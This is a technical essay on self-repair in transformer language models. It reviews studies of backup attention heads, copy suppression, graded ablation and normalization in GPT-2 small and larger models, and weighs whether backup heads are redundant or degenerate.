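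Gong and colleagues also removed all eleven heads together. This reduced the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from adding up the reductions from removing each head alone. Fruit flies that lack both fasciclin I and the Abelson kinase show the same pattern. Half of the logit difference remained, though, and the model still got 71 percent of the prompts right.

The backup heads respond gradually as the name movers weaken. When the team scaled down the name movers' output in four equal steps, the average damage from then removing a single backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. If a backup switched on only when the name movers failed, the damage from removing it would stay flat and then jump.

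### Finding backups by removing heads twice

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they knew which two names to compare. Gong and colleagues wanted a method that would work without such knowledge, given only the set S of heads to remove first. Their conditional co-ablation score compares the effect of removing a head u before and after the removal of S:

score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z_0 − z_u).

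Here z_0 stands for the logits of the intact model, and the other subscripts show what is missing. E measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of that change across all tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Suppose the model gives two names a probability of 0.5 each, and removing a head lowers one logit by 2 and leaves the other alone. The average drop is 1, each logit's drop differs from that average by 1, and E is 1. If both logits fell by 2, E would be 0, which is right because the probabilities wouldn't change.

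Subtracting the second term separates backups from heads that are important with or without the name movers. Those heads have a large effect in both cases, so their scores are close to zero. A backup has a larger effect when the name movers are removed, so its score is positive.

The team ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight known backups ranked. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so guessing gives 0.5. Their score reached 0.941. Ranking by the first term alone gave 0.758. Attribution scores, which use gradients to estimate each head's importance in the intact model, reached 0.665 at best.

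These results depend on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall effect on the output. With these sets as S, the AUC was only about 0.40, so the score doesn't simply pick out heads that become important after any disturbance to the model. Normalization doesn't explain the score's performance either, because holding the divisors throughout the network at their values in the intact model raised the AUC to 0.983.

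Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are known backups, and only six of the top 20 are. Some of the other high-scoring heads may be backups that the 2 percent threshold left out. Gong and colleagues also listed five likely backups using only the heads' behaviour in the intact model, and two of these (11.1 and 11.6) were not among the original eight.

They also tested whether the eight top-ranked heads could replace the backups in an account of the circuit. Wang and colleagues had proposed that a complete account of a circuit should respond to removals as the whole model does. Without any backups, the circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the model's by 0.47. Adding the known backups reduced the gap to 0.30, and adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced it to 0.24. But ranking by the first term alone reduced it to 0.18 despite finding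 only one of the known backups, so a small gap is weak evidence that the right heads have been found.

In another test, the team removed the name movers together with eight top-ranked heads and compared the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. They describe the match as close. The average distance in logit difference was 0.99 for the top-ranked heads, only slightly better than the 1.24 for heads chosen at random. The match was clearly better in the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

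### A proof that a backup can look irrelevant

The low figures for attribution scores raise the question of whether a better score could find backups without removing anything. Gong and colleagues prove that this can be impossible for any score that depends only on a head's activation, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of removing that head alone.

The proof constructs a simple model with two heads, b and n, whose activations are both 1. Let q be 1 while the heads in S are present and 0 once they are gone, and let the logits be

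z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)a_b] w,

where a_b is the activation of b and w is a fixed change to the logits, such as one that favours the right answer. The activation of n appears nowhere.

While S is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever a_b is, so neither changing b slightly nor removing it affects the logits. The same is true of n, so the two heads have the same activation, gradient and removal effect, and any score in the class must give them the same value. Once S is removed, the bracket equals a_b. Head b then supplies all of w, so removing b removes w, while removing n still has no effect.

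The village's tank would be like b if a valve kept it shut while the pump maintained the pressure. A second full tank, not connected to any pipe, would be like n. Draining either tank would make no difference at the taps while the pump was running, and only draining the first would matter after it stopped.

The argument is sound but limited. It shows that such a model can exist, but not that training produces one, and the backups in GPT-2 small are not perfectly dormant. It also applies only to scores that consider each head in isolation. Gong and colleagues themselves report that the known backups tend to be active on the same prompts as the name movers. Ranking heads by this correlation in the intact model identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to the correct name gives 0.96. So someone who already knows the name movers, or what they attend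 to, can find these backups without removing any heads.

A second proposition shows that the comparison measures how u interacts with the heads already removed. For a single removed head s, define the interaction between s and u as the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. If removing s has an effect of 1, removing u has no effect and removing both has an effect of 3, the interaction is 2. Removing s has therefore increased the effect of removing u from 0 to 2, an increase equal to the interaction. When S contains several heads, the increase equals the sum of u's interactions with each head in S, with each pair, and so on up to the whole set. The number of experiments needed to measure all of these interactions separately rises exponentially with the size of S, whereas the score needs only two experiments per candidate.

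This is an identity that holds for any system, so, like the damage from a double knockout, it can't be used to tell how the interaction arises. Heads 9.0 and 9.7, for example, could score highly without changing their behaviour. Evidence that heads change their behaviour has to come from experiments like the one that froze the backups.

### Other tasks and larger models

No other model has a comparable list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues used indirect tests in other models. In GPT-2 small, they also removed four kinds of heads, one kind at a time, and froze each remaining head to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The score agreed only weakly with this measure in 11 of 12 cases, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

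They then tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads, then either the ten remaining heads with the highest scores or ten random heads. Removing the high-scoring heads did more damage in every model, by a factor of 1.9 to 22.5.

This support is weaker than it appears. Scores computed on the intact model also beat random selection in nearly every case, and the best of them did slightly better on average than the new score, causing 6.9 times the random damage against 6.7. The new score came first in only four of the eight models. Heavy damage also doesn't show that the removed heads were backups, since removing any heads that matter for the task would cause it. Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that induction heads aren't repaired at all.

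Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide better evidence on larger models because they kept to the indirect-object task and measured the response directly. They removed the heads that retrieve the correct name from six Pythia models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. The smallest model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest restored only about 0.12.

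Backup heads still mattered in the larger models. When Gupta and colleagues fixed the outputs of the most responsive heads at their intact values, the damage increased in all six. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the damage after a removal worth 0.85 rose from 0.58 to 0.88. The response was also more spread out in that model, where it took 34 heads to account for 90 percent of the positive response, compared with one head in the model with 1 billion parameters.

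## Whether other components take over or only stop opposing

One component can be a copy of another, or a different part with the same effect, only if it does the other's work. Self-repair doesn't establish that. In the earlier example, a head contributed 3 units to a logit difference of 5, and removing it lowered the difference only to 4, so changes elsewhere restored 2 units. At least three different changes could do this:

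| | Removed head | Second component | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 3 → 0 | 0 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 5 → 4 |
| Release of opposition | 3 → 0 | −2 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 5 → 4 |
| Rescaling | 3 → 0 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 5 → 4 |

In substitution, the second component supplies part of what the removed head supplied. In release, it had been lowering the logit difference and stops doing so. In rescaling, no other component changes its output, but the final normalization divides the stream by half as much, which doubles whatever is left. (Real divisors change much less than this.)

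If the village's pipes had a relief valve that let water out at high pressure, the valve would close when the pump failed, and the taps would lose less water than the pump had been delivering. This would be a release of opposition. The valve would not be a backup, because it never supplied any water.

### Copy suppression

The clearest known case of release is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) studied what this head does on ordinary web text. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love" because that word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war".

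The head's weights fit this description. For about 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. When the input at the current position predicts a single token, the head attends to that token more than to any other in about 96 percent of cases. The team then removed everything the head does except lowering the logit of an attended token, and kept that effect only for the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. The description doesn't explain exactly when the head responds or how strongly.

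In the indirect-object task, the name movers copy "Mary", and head 10.7 suppresses it, though not enough to change the answer. Without the name movers, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it opposes the answer less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in one narrow test to this mechanism.

Copy suppression may also explain why training produces self-repair. Head 10.7 improves the model's predictions on average by correcting overconfident copying, and self-repair could be a by-product of that correction. This explanation is simpler than the conjecture that training sometimes breaks components temporarily, although the team leaves open why such heads form.

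### Ablation as a dose

Deleting a component compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a second component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the loss. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the average logit of the "true" tokens minus that of the "false" tokens and reversed the sign for false statements, so a positive margin always meant a correct answer.

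Most of the components were single MLP neurons, and most of the rest were single directions in the output of an attention head. In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the signal. Giving them the values they had on the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the margin.

Let m be the average of a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself. The researchers set the neuron to

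a(λ) = m − λΔ/2,

where λ is the dose. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. A dose of −1 sets it to 2, its value on the false statement.

Ordinary ablations also apply a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose its size. Zero ablation of this neuron applies a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, it applies a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct signal. The dose from mean ablation averages roughly zero over a balanced set of statements, but on some pairs it was as large as 5.1 in either direction. The dose from resample ablation is near 1 if the replacement comes from a statement with the same truth value and near −1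 otherwise.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component supported the correct answer. They gave the component the value it had on the partner statement, with the core dosed there too, and recorded how far the margin fell. If the margin rose instead, the component had been opposing the correct answer. They found that this contribution, E, roughly follows a straight line:

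E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the effect of the core's signal on that contribution. A component is a counterweight if its γ is negative and a relay if its γ is positive, because it then passes the signal on. The contribution of a component that switched on would stay level until the core's signal fell below some threshold, and then rise.

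### One neuron in Gemma

Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of the Gemma model promotes the word "wrong". If we add its contributions on true and false statements, the fitted line is

E(λ) = −0.44 − 1.45λ.

| Dose | Measured contribution | Contribution on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| −3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| −5 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| −7 | 3.9 | 9.7 |

Nearly half of the rise from −2.1 to 3.9 happens at doses beyond −1, where the core has values that neither statement would produce and the straight line no longer holds. The rise therefore may not show a backup taking over, although it looks like one.

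The line is still slightly below zero at a dose of 0, where the core's signal is gone, so removing the signal only reduces the neuron's opposition. The neuron starts to support the correct answer at a dose of about −0.3, when the core has begun to favour the wrong one. The neuron seems to oppose whichever answer the core favours, much as head 10.7 suppresses whichever word earlier components have copied.

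Ahmad and colleagues point out that reversing a counterweight's response in this way requires an intervention like theirs, which moves the core in opposite directions for true and false statements. If the line holds, an ablation that sets the core to the same value for both can stop the counterweight from opposing the core but can't reverse its response.

### How well the straight line holds

The researchers fitted a line for each of 81 components that the core could influence. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly failed the test. The researchers had picked components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may not outnumber relays in general.

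They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The lines explained from 65 percent (Mistral) to 91 percent (Llama) of the variance in the new measurements. This test is fairly easy because the new doses lie between the old ones, where any smooth curve would do well, and a curve through the three original points did better than the line. The response is therefore smooth and close to straight, which is good evidence against a switch that turns on at one fixed dose.

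It is weaker evidence against switches in general, because the researchers averaged each measurement over hundreds of statement pairs. If a component switched on at a different dose for each pair, the averaged curve could still be nearly straight. Gong and colleagues also averaged over prompts, so the gradual response they found when they weakened the name movers in steps has the same limitation.

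The model's weights provide separate evidence that the response exists before anyone intervenes. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later component reads. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't predict whether a component is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates with the component's contribution in the intact model about as well as with the slope, so it may not be specific to the slope. The response also predates instruction tuning. In the base version of Gemma, neuron 7088 goes from −1.0 to 3.8 over the same range of doses.

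All of these results come from one kind of question, with the answer read at a single token. It is unclear whether they would hold for longer answers. The researchers also don't rule out components elsewhere that have almost no link to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

### The heads in the indirect-object task

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, and pairs of sentences in which the two names were swapped. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of these follow the line, and all seven are counterweights. They include four of the eight known backups (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) and even a name mover, 10.0.

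Head 10.7 has the steepest slope, −0.89, while the slopes of the other six heads add up to −0.36. Because the main function of head 10.7 is suppression, this suggests that much of the self-repair in this circuit comes from reduced opposition.

Two other known backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. This is surprising for 10.6, whose direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. The methods may explain the difference, since Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's output and measured total effects, while Gong and colleagues set it to zero and measured direct contributions. The negative result also depends on the choice of reference values. All ten heads had reliable slopes when Ahmad and colleagues used the reference values from the procedure in their true-or-false experiment.

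The remaining head, 11.10, is the other negative name mover, and its response was curved. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that it also suppresses copying, though less than 10.7 does. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the core influences 11.10 largely through 10.7. When they included 10.7 in the swap, the response became nearly straight, with a slope of −0.27. Their explanation is plausible and they tested it directly, but the law becomes hard to refute if researchers may attribute any curved response to an intermediate head.

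### Support and opposition in one component

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of a link that was already active, not a reaction to damage. This conclusion combines the claim that the response is proportional and exists in the intact model with the claim that the responding components had been opposing the answer. A negative slope supports only the first claim.

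One direction in the output of a Mistral attention head (head 20 in layer 22) has the line

E(λ) = 0.302 − 0.083λ.

It contributes 0.22 in the intact model and 0.30 once the core's signal is gone. It is a counterweight, but it does not oppose the correct answer at any dose between 1 and −1. We could say that the core's signal suppresses 0.08 of a possible 0.30, or that the component supports the correct answer and contributes more when the core fails. Both accurately describe the same line. Name mover 10.0 is similar. It directly supports the correct name in the intact model and still has a negative slope.

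A proportional response doesn't rule out substitution, because even a perfect backup can follow the law. In the model that Gong and colleagues constructed for their proof, the backup contributes nothing while the primary heads are present and replaces them completely when they are gone. If the primary signal q falls gradually from 1 to 0, the backup contributes 1 − q. This is a straight line with an own value of 1 and a slope of −1, so the backup meets the definition of a counterweight.

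The own value is more informative than the slope. If it is positive, the component provides at least some of the support for the answer, even without the upstream signal. If it is zero, the component has only stopped opposing the answer, and if it is negative, the component still opposes it to some extent. By this test, neuron 7088 is a case of release, while the Mistral direction and the constructed backup provide some of the support themselves.

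The hand-off in GPT-2 small probably involves both heads taking over and heads ceasing to oppose. Some backup heads, such as 10.6, already slightly favoured the correct name in the intact model, so their growth can't come only from weaker opposition. But head 11.2 favoured the wrong name in the intact model, so part of the backup group's growth must come from weaker opposition. The heads outside both groups went from opposing the correct name overall to supporting it, but this could have happened without any of them starting to help, if some had always helped and others stopped opposing.

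Freezing heads at their old outputs doesn't separate the two cases either. The logit difference falls whether freezing prevents a backup from taking over or an opposing head from opposing less. Gong and colleagues also froze eight heads ranked by how much their direct contributions had grown, a selection that repeatedly included head 10.7. This lowered the logit difference by 1.62, nearly three times the 0.57 drop from freezing the known backups. The backups' response does matter, but much of the self-repair in this circuit appears to come from heads that oppose the answer less.

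### How much normalization explains

If rescaling by normalization were the only change, every contribution would be multiplied by the same positive ratio, and none could go from negative to positive. Ahmad and colleagues use this ratio to limit how much of their result normalization could explain. For neuron 7088 on true statements at a dose of −7, the ratio was 0.926. Rescaling alone would have moved the neuron's contribution from −1.42 to about −1.31, a rise of 0.105. The actual rise was 2.64, so normalization accounts for at most 4 percent of it. The highest share among the three neurons they checked, in three of the models, was 4.5 percent.

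The researchers point out that this limit applies to swaps but not to deletions. Deleting an important component usually shrinks the stream, but a swap replaces the component's value with another, and a large dose can enlarge the stream. This happened on true statements in Gemma and Qwen, so rescaling weakened the remaining contributions.

Separate evidence comes from an actual deletion, in which Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the normalization divisors fixed. The known backups kept about 80 percent of the growth in their ablation effects, so about a fifth of that growth depended on normalization. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, so rescaling had made those heads look more important after the removal than they otherwise would have.

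Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of self-repair to normalization. They removed single heads on general text, so their figure needn't match either of the others. Their experiments also include cases where rescaling is the only possible explanation. In the Pythia models, each layer's attention heads and MLP work in parallel, so only normalization and the unembedding follow a head in the last layer. For one such head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

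## Which relation describes backup heads

The argument that backup heads are degenerate has three premises. Backup heads perform some of the function of the heads they back up, they are not copies of those heads, and the two kinds of head would behave differently in some other context. The first two are enough under the definition used here, which requires a difference in structure. The third would show that this difference affects the output. For most of the eight known backups in GPT-2 small, the evidence is fairly good for the first two premises but much weaker for the third.

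### Whether the backups do the missing work

When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the backups' combined contribution to the logit difference rose by 1.11, which is 44 percent of what the name movers had supplied. The backups' contribution nearly tripled, but their output vectors grew only about 15 percent longer on average. If the backups had written the same thing more strongly, their contribution would have grown by a similar percentage, plus a little from normalization, so most of the change must be in what they write.

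No single backup comes close to a name mover, though. The name movers contributed 0.84 each on average in the intact model, and the backups contributed about 0.21 each after the removal. The outputs are the same only if we define the output loosely, as favouring "Mary" over "John", or compare the whole group of backups with the whole group of name movers.

The name movers may also have effects that the logit difference doesn't measure, because later layers can use their output. McGrath and colleagues raise this problem for whole layers, and it applies to heads too. When a layer is removed, a later layer might restore only the effect on the logits, or it might also replace the information that the missing layer would have passed on. Distinguishing these possibilities would require removing several layers in combination. The first premise therefore holds for the group with respect to the choice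 between the two names.

### Whether the backups are copies

The simplest evidence against copying is which layers the heads are in. Heads in the same layer receive the same input, so two exact copies in one layer would produce the same output on every text. Six of the eight backups share a layer with a name mover. None of these six can be a copy of the name mover in its layer, because Wang and colleagues identified name movers by direct effects much larger than those of other heads. The argument doesn't cover the two backups in layer 11, or the possibility that a layer-10 backup is a copy of a name mover in layer 9.

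Comparing weights could settle those cases too. Every head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from there and what it writes. In GPT-2 small, each matrix uses 64 directions in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how far the directions of two heads overlap:

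PK = Σ cos² θ_i,

where θ_1 to θ_64 are the angles between the best-matched directions of the two heads. If the heads had ten directions in common and the rest were perpendicular, PK would be 10. Random sets of directions would average 64²/768, or about 5.3, and the average for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is 7.65. Exact copies would score 64 on all four matrices. (A score of 64 wouldn't prove copying, because two heads can use the same directions but combine them differently.)

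Yamagiwa and colleagues then checked whether heads with the same role overlap more than other heads. The table gives the probability that a pair from the named group overlaps more than a pair that isn't, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Matrix | Name movers | Backups | Induction heads | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.997 | 0.922 | 0.967 | 0.952 |
| Key | 0.995 | 0.926 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
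| Value | 0.821 | 0.753 | 0.709 | 0.994 |
| Output | 0.712 | 0.332 | 0.842 | 0.997 |

Exact copies would score close to 1 in every row, but the backups do not score close to 1 in any row. For the output matrix, about two thirds of other pairs overlap more than a typical pair of backups does. The eight backups are therefore not all copies of one another, although a particular pair might be. The pattern suggests that the backups find names in similar ways but write in different directions. Depth may explain some of this pattern. All the name movers and backups are in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, and overlap between heads in the same layer tends to rise with depth for queries and keys and to fall for values and outputs.

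The same study also uses Procrustes similarity, which gives much higher figures for the output matrix (0.802 for the backups and 1.000 for the name movers). But this is the wrong measure for deciding whether two heads write the same thing, because it first rotates one head's directions to fit the other's as well as possible. Two heads can therefore count as similar even if they write in perpendicular directions.

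These comparisons are within groups, so they don't show how similar a backup is to a name mover. (The list of backups also differs slightly from Wang's, with head 11.3 in place of 9.0.) However, the directions in which S-inhibition head 8.10 writes overlap strongly with the query directions of both name mover 9.6 and backups 10.1 and 10.6. These overlaps were among the 20 largest of that kind out of 9,504 pairs. All three heads probably use the same cue about which name to avoid, which fits Rushing and Nanda's suggestion that name movers and backups respond to a common cue. But heads that work differently can respond to the same cue, so this is no evidence that the heads are copies.

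The groups also differ in their attention patterns. In Gong and colleagues' prompts, the backups gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Wang and colleagues found an average of 0.59 for the name movers, on a wider range of sentences. Only four of the eight backups attend mainly to the correct name.

Low activity in the intact model is weaker evidence than it seems that a backup head is not a copy. The village could install a second pump of the same make and set its pressure switch lower, so that it started only when the first pump stopped. The second pump would be a copy even though it was idle most of the time. Similarly, a backup head in a later layer might be idle only because an earlier head has already used up the cue.

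### The case for redundancy

A defender of redundancy could argue that the backups are like the idle pump. A name mover attends to a name and copies it to the output, and most of the backups do the same. If this is the right description of the mechanism, the groups differ mainly in when they act, and their other differences are no more structural than two pumps' serial numbers. Rushing and Nanda found that the backups start moving names when given the name movers' usual input, which supports this view. The three name movers look even more alike, since each nearly always copies the name it attends to and their query and key matrices are among the most similar in the model.

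The description "copies the attended name to the output" leaves out which name the head attends to. Head 11.2 fits the description but favours the wrong name in the intact model. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 also fit it, but they copy both names, which does little to help the model choose between them. A grain that groups these heads together is too coarse, because they behave differently on the ordinary sentence about Mary and John, which is surely a context that matters.

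We could repair the description by adding "and attends mainly to the correct name", which leaves heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10. The case for redundancy is better for these heads. But 10.6 gets the same input as name mover 10.0 and makes a much smaller contribution, so the two differ in more than when they act. In the pump comparison, they would be pumps with the same pressure switch but different capacities.

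The case is strongest among the name movers themselves, especially between 9.6 and 9.9, which share a layer. Even here the output matrices are a problem, because for an average pair of name movers, roughly 3,000 of the other 10,293 pairs of heads overlap more in the directions they write to. This is a ranking, so it doesn't show how large the overlap between 9.6 and 9.9 is.

### Why an OR gate can't decide

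The pattern of damage might show which relation holds. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate, each consisting of a component and the inputs it receives from earlier components. In an AND gate, the component stops affecting the result if any input is missing. In an OR gate, it still affects the result as long as one input remains. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share.

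Chen and colleagues use two experiments to tell the gates apart. Noising starts from an ordinary prompt and replaces activity with what a corrupted prompt produces, for example a prompt where a third name replaces the second "John". Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the original activity. If either of two inputs is enough, replacing one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring one brings the answer back. A connection that matters only under denoising therefore belongs to an OR gate, one that matters only under noising belongs to an AND gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER.

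Two identical pumps would pass this test for an OR gate. With both running, stopping one doesn't interrupt the water at the taps, and with both off, starting one restores it. The pump and the tank would pass too. Chen and colleagues illustrate the OR gate with two identical paths, but their definition requires only that either input be sufficient. Fasciclin I and the Abelson kinase are not copies of each other, but they also form an OR gate if the output is a nervous system without gross defects.

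In the indirect-object circuit, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates received inputs almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND gates combined heads with different functions. They infer that the inputs to an OR gate are probably interchangeable. But the functional labels come from Wang and colleagues, who sorted the heads by what they do in this same task. The result therefore confirms only that the heads feeding an OR gate share a function in this task, which both degeneracy and redundancy require. Showing that the heads are interchangeable in general would require testing them on other tasks.

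The known backups fit an OR gate only imperfectly. Removing all eleven name movers and backups leaves half the logit difference, and the backups already contribute to it when the name movers are present, as inputs to an ADDER would.

### The cases one by one

The verdicts below treat each head as a separate structure and, unless otherwise noted in the table, the choice between the two names as the output.

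| Case | Relation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The three name movers among themselves | Undecided | Similar queries and keys, less similar outputs |
| Backups 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Degeneracy, provisionally | Same job, but not copies of the name movers beside them |
| Backups 10.2, 11.9 | Degeneracy | They attend to both names and copy both |
| Backup 11.2 | Degeneracy | It favours "John" at first and "Mary" after the removal |
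| Backup 9.7 | Undecided | It is unclear what it writes |
| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Degeneracy, for the position of the first "John" | They find it by different routes |
| Induction heads among themselves | Mixed | Some part ways on random text, others may not |
| Release of opposition | Neither | No component takes over the work |
| Normalization | Neither | No component changes what it does |

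It is unclear whether the name movers are redundant or degenerate, partly because of head 10.0. This head is in a later layer than the other two, 9.6 and 9.9, and Ahmad and colleagues found that it contributes less as their signal grows. The earlier heads can't respond to 10.0 in this way. If a head's layer is part of its structure, 10.0 is not a copy of either, but it might be if we consider only the weights.

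The classification of the first four backups is provisional because the third premise is missing. They differ from the name movers in how much they contribute, but a difference in amount alone, as with a smaller pump that works whenever a larger one does, would hardly be an interesting case of degeneracy. Most heads in both groups also help with repeated sequences of random tokens, so their behavior in that context doesn't clearly separate the groups either.

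No further experiment is needed to show that head 11.2 meets the third premise. The two contexts are the intact model, where the head favours "John", and the model without name movers, where it favours "Mary", as the name movers did. This change is partly a release of opposition, since the head stopped favouring "John". But Wang and colleagues chose the head because it contributed positively after the removal, so the change is more than release.

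Whether two heads have the same function depends on which output is measured. If head 9.7 works by lowering the logit for "John", as one of Wang and colleagues' two descriptions implies, it can have the same effect on the logit difference as a head that raises "Mary". Suppose "Mary", "John" and "them" are the only candidates and all have equal logits. Raising "Mary" by 2 gives it a probability of 79 percent. Lowering "John" by 2 produces the same logit difference but leaves "Mary" at 47 percent, because "them" is still just as likely. The two heads would be degenerate if the output is the logit difference between the names, but would not have the same function if it is the probability of the correct name.

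The clearest degeneracy in this circuit may lie further upstream. Duplicate token heads and induction heads both appear to pass the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads, though they compute it in different ways. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of both groups with those they would have had if the first "John" were in a different place. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. They altered both groups together, so the result doesn't show how much each group contributes.

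The duplicate token heads and induction heads are degenerate, but neither group is a good backup for the other. With only the known circuit running, the logit difference was about 3. It fell to 0.60 when the duplicate token heads were removed and to 0.97 when the induction heads were removed. Both groups produce the position signal, which seems to be strong enough only when both contribute.

There is already some evidence that heads within each group diverge. Head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first, though more diffusely than duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0. On repeated random tokens, the other two heads still attend strongly to the earlier copy of a token, but 0.10 doesn't. Wang and colleagues found that on ordinary text it attended mostly to the current token, but attended to an earlier occurrence when the token was a repeated name. Head 0.10 is therefore degenerate with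 the other two, because it resembles them on names but not on arbitrary tokens, although part of the evidence is informal.

The induction heads divide similarly. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend as expected both in the sentences about names and on random tokens. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 also attend to the word after the first "John", though less selectively. However, neither was in the top ten when Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the model's heads by their induction behaviour on random tokens. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 also affect the S-inhibition heads differently, by influencing where those heads attend instead of what they copy. It is unclear whether 5.5 and 6.9 are near copies, because induction heads have very similar keys as a group but could still differ in what they write.

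Release of opposition is neither redundancy nor degeneracy, because the component that stops opposing the answer never did the missing head's work. This rules out both relations between head 10.7 and the name movers, but heads 10.7 and 11.10 could still be redundant or degenerate with each other as suppressors of copied names. Judging by the overlap of their weights, they look more like copies of each other than the heads in any other group in the table above. But 11.10's queries also overlap strongly with what 10.7 writes. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' suspicion that 11.10 responds to the name movers largely through 10.7, and means that the two heads aren't interchangeable in their current positions.

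### Gradient descent, selection and design

Edelman and Gally expected degeneracy in evolved systems because selection acts on whole organisms and nobody gives each part a separate job. A transformer's weights come from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the model's prediction error. If this process resembles selection, we may have some reason to expect degenerate heads before looking at any.

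Gradient descent resembles selection in that it depends only on the performance of the whole. No engineer assigns head 9.6 to move names and head 10.6 to serve as a backup. But it differs from selection because the gradient gives each weight its own correction. Edelman and Gally's argument assumes that selection can't act on single parts separately. Gradient descent can, so their argument doesn't carry over as it stands.

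Gradient descent has its own reason for producing overlap. Suppose the model needs a total contribution of 3 from two heads that contribute a and b, and the error is (a + b − 3)². The gradient is the same for both, so both grow at the same rate. If they start at 0.5 and 0.1, they finish at 1.7 and 1.3. Neither takes the whole job, and neither becomes an idle spare. (In a real head the contribution depends on several matrices multiplied together, which may let a head that starts ahead pull further ahead.)

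A perfectly dormant backup gets no such support. In the model Gong and colleagues constructed for their proof, small changes to the backup have no effect while the primary heads are present, so its gradient is zero. Training would not build such a backup, or repair it if other changes damaged it. The same problem arose for duplicate genes, where selection can't protect an overlap that makes no difference. The known backup heads avoid this problem because they contribute a little in the intact model and are active in other tasks, so they can persist for the same reason as a duplicated gene with several functions.

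In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say they think training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant modules, but that redundancy is more likely when researchers look at only one part of a model's training data or behaviour. Heads that match on one kind of text and differ on others are degenerate. It is therefore reasonable to expect degeneracy, but measurement is still needed to confirm it. Gradient descent does not separate exact copies, since two identical heads in one layer receive identical updates. Such copies are rare mainly because training starts from random weights.

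Dropout would favour sharing more strongly. Suppose it switches off each head with a probability of 0.1 and scales up the remaining outputs so that the average stays the same. The expected error is then

(a + b − 3)² + (a² + b²)/9.

The lowest error is 0.90 with one head and 0.47 with two equal heads. A later head that contributed only when the first was missing could reduce the error further, to 0.09, so dropout could also favor a true standby.

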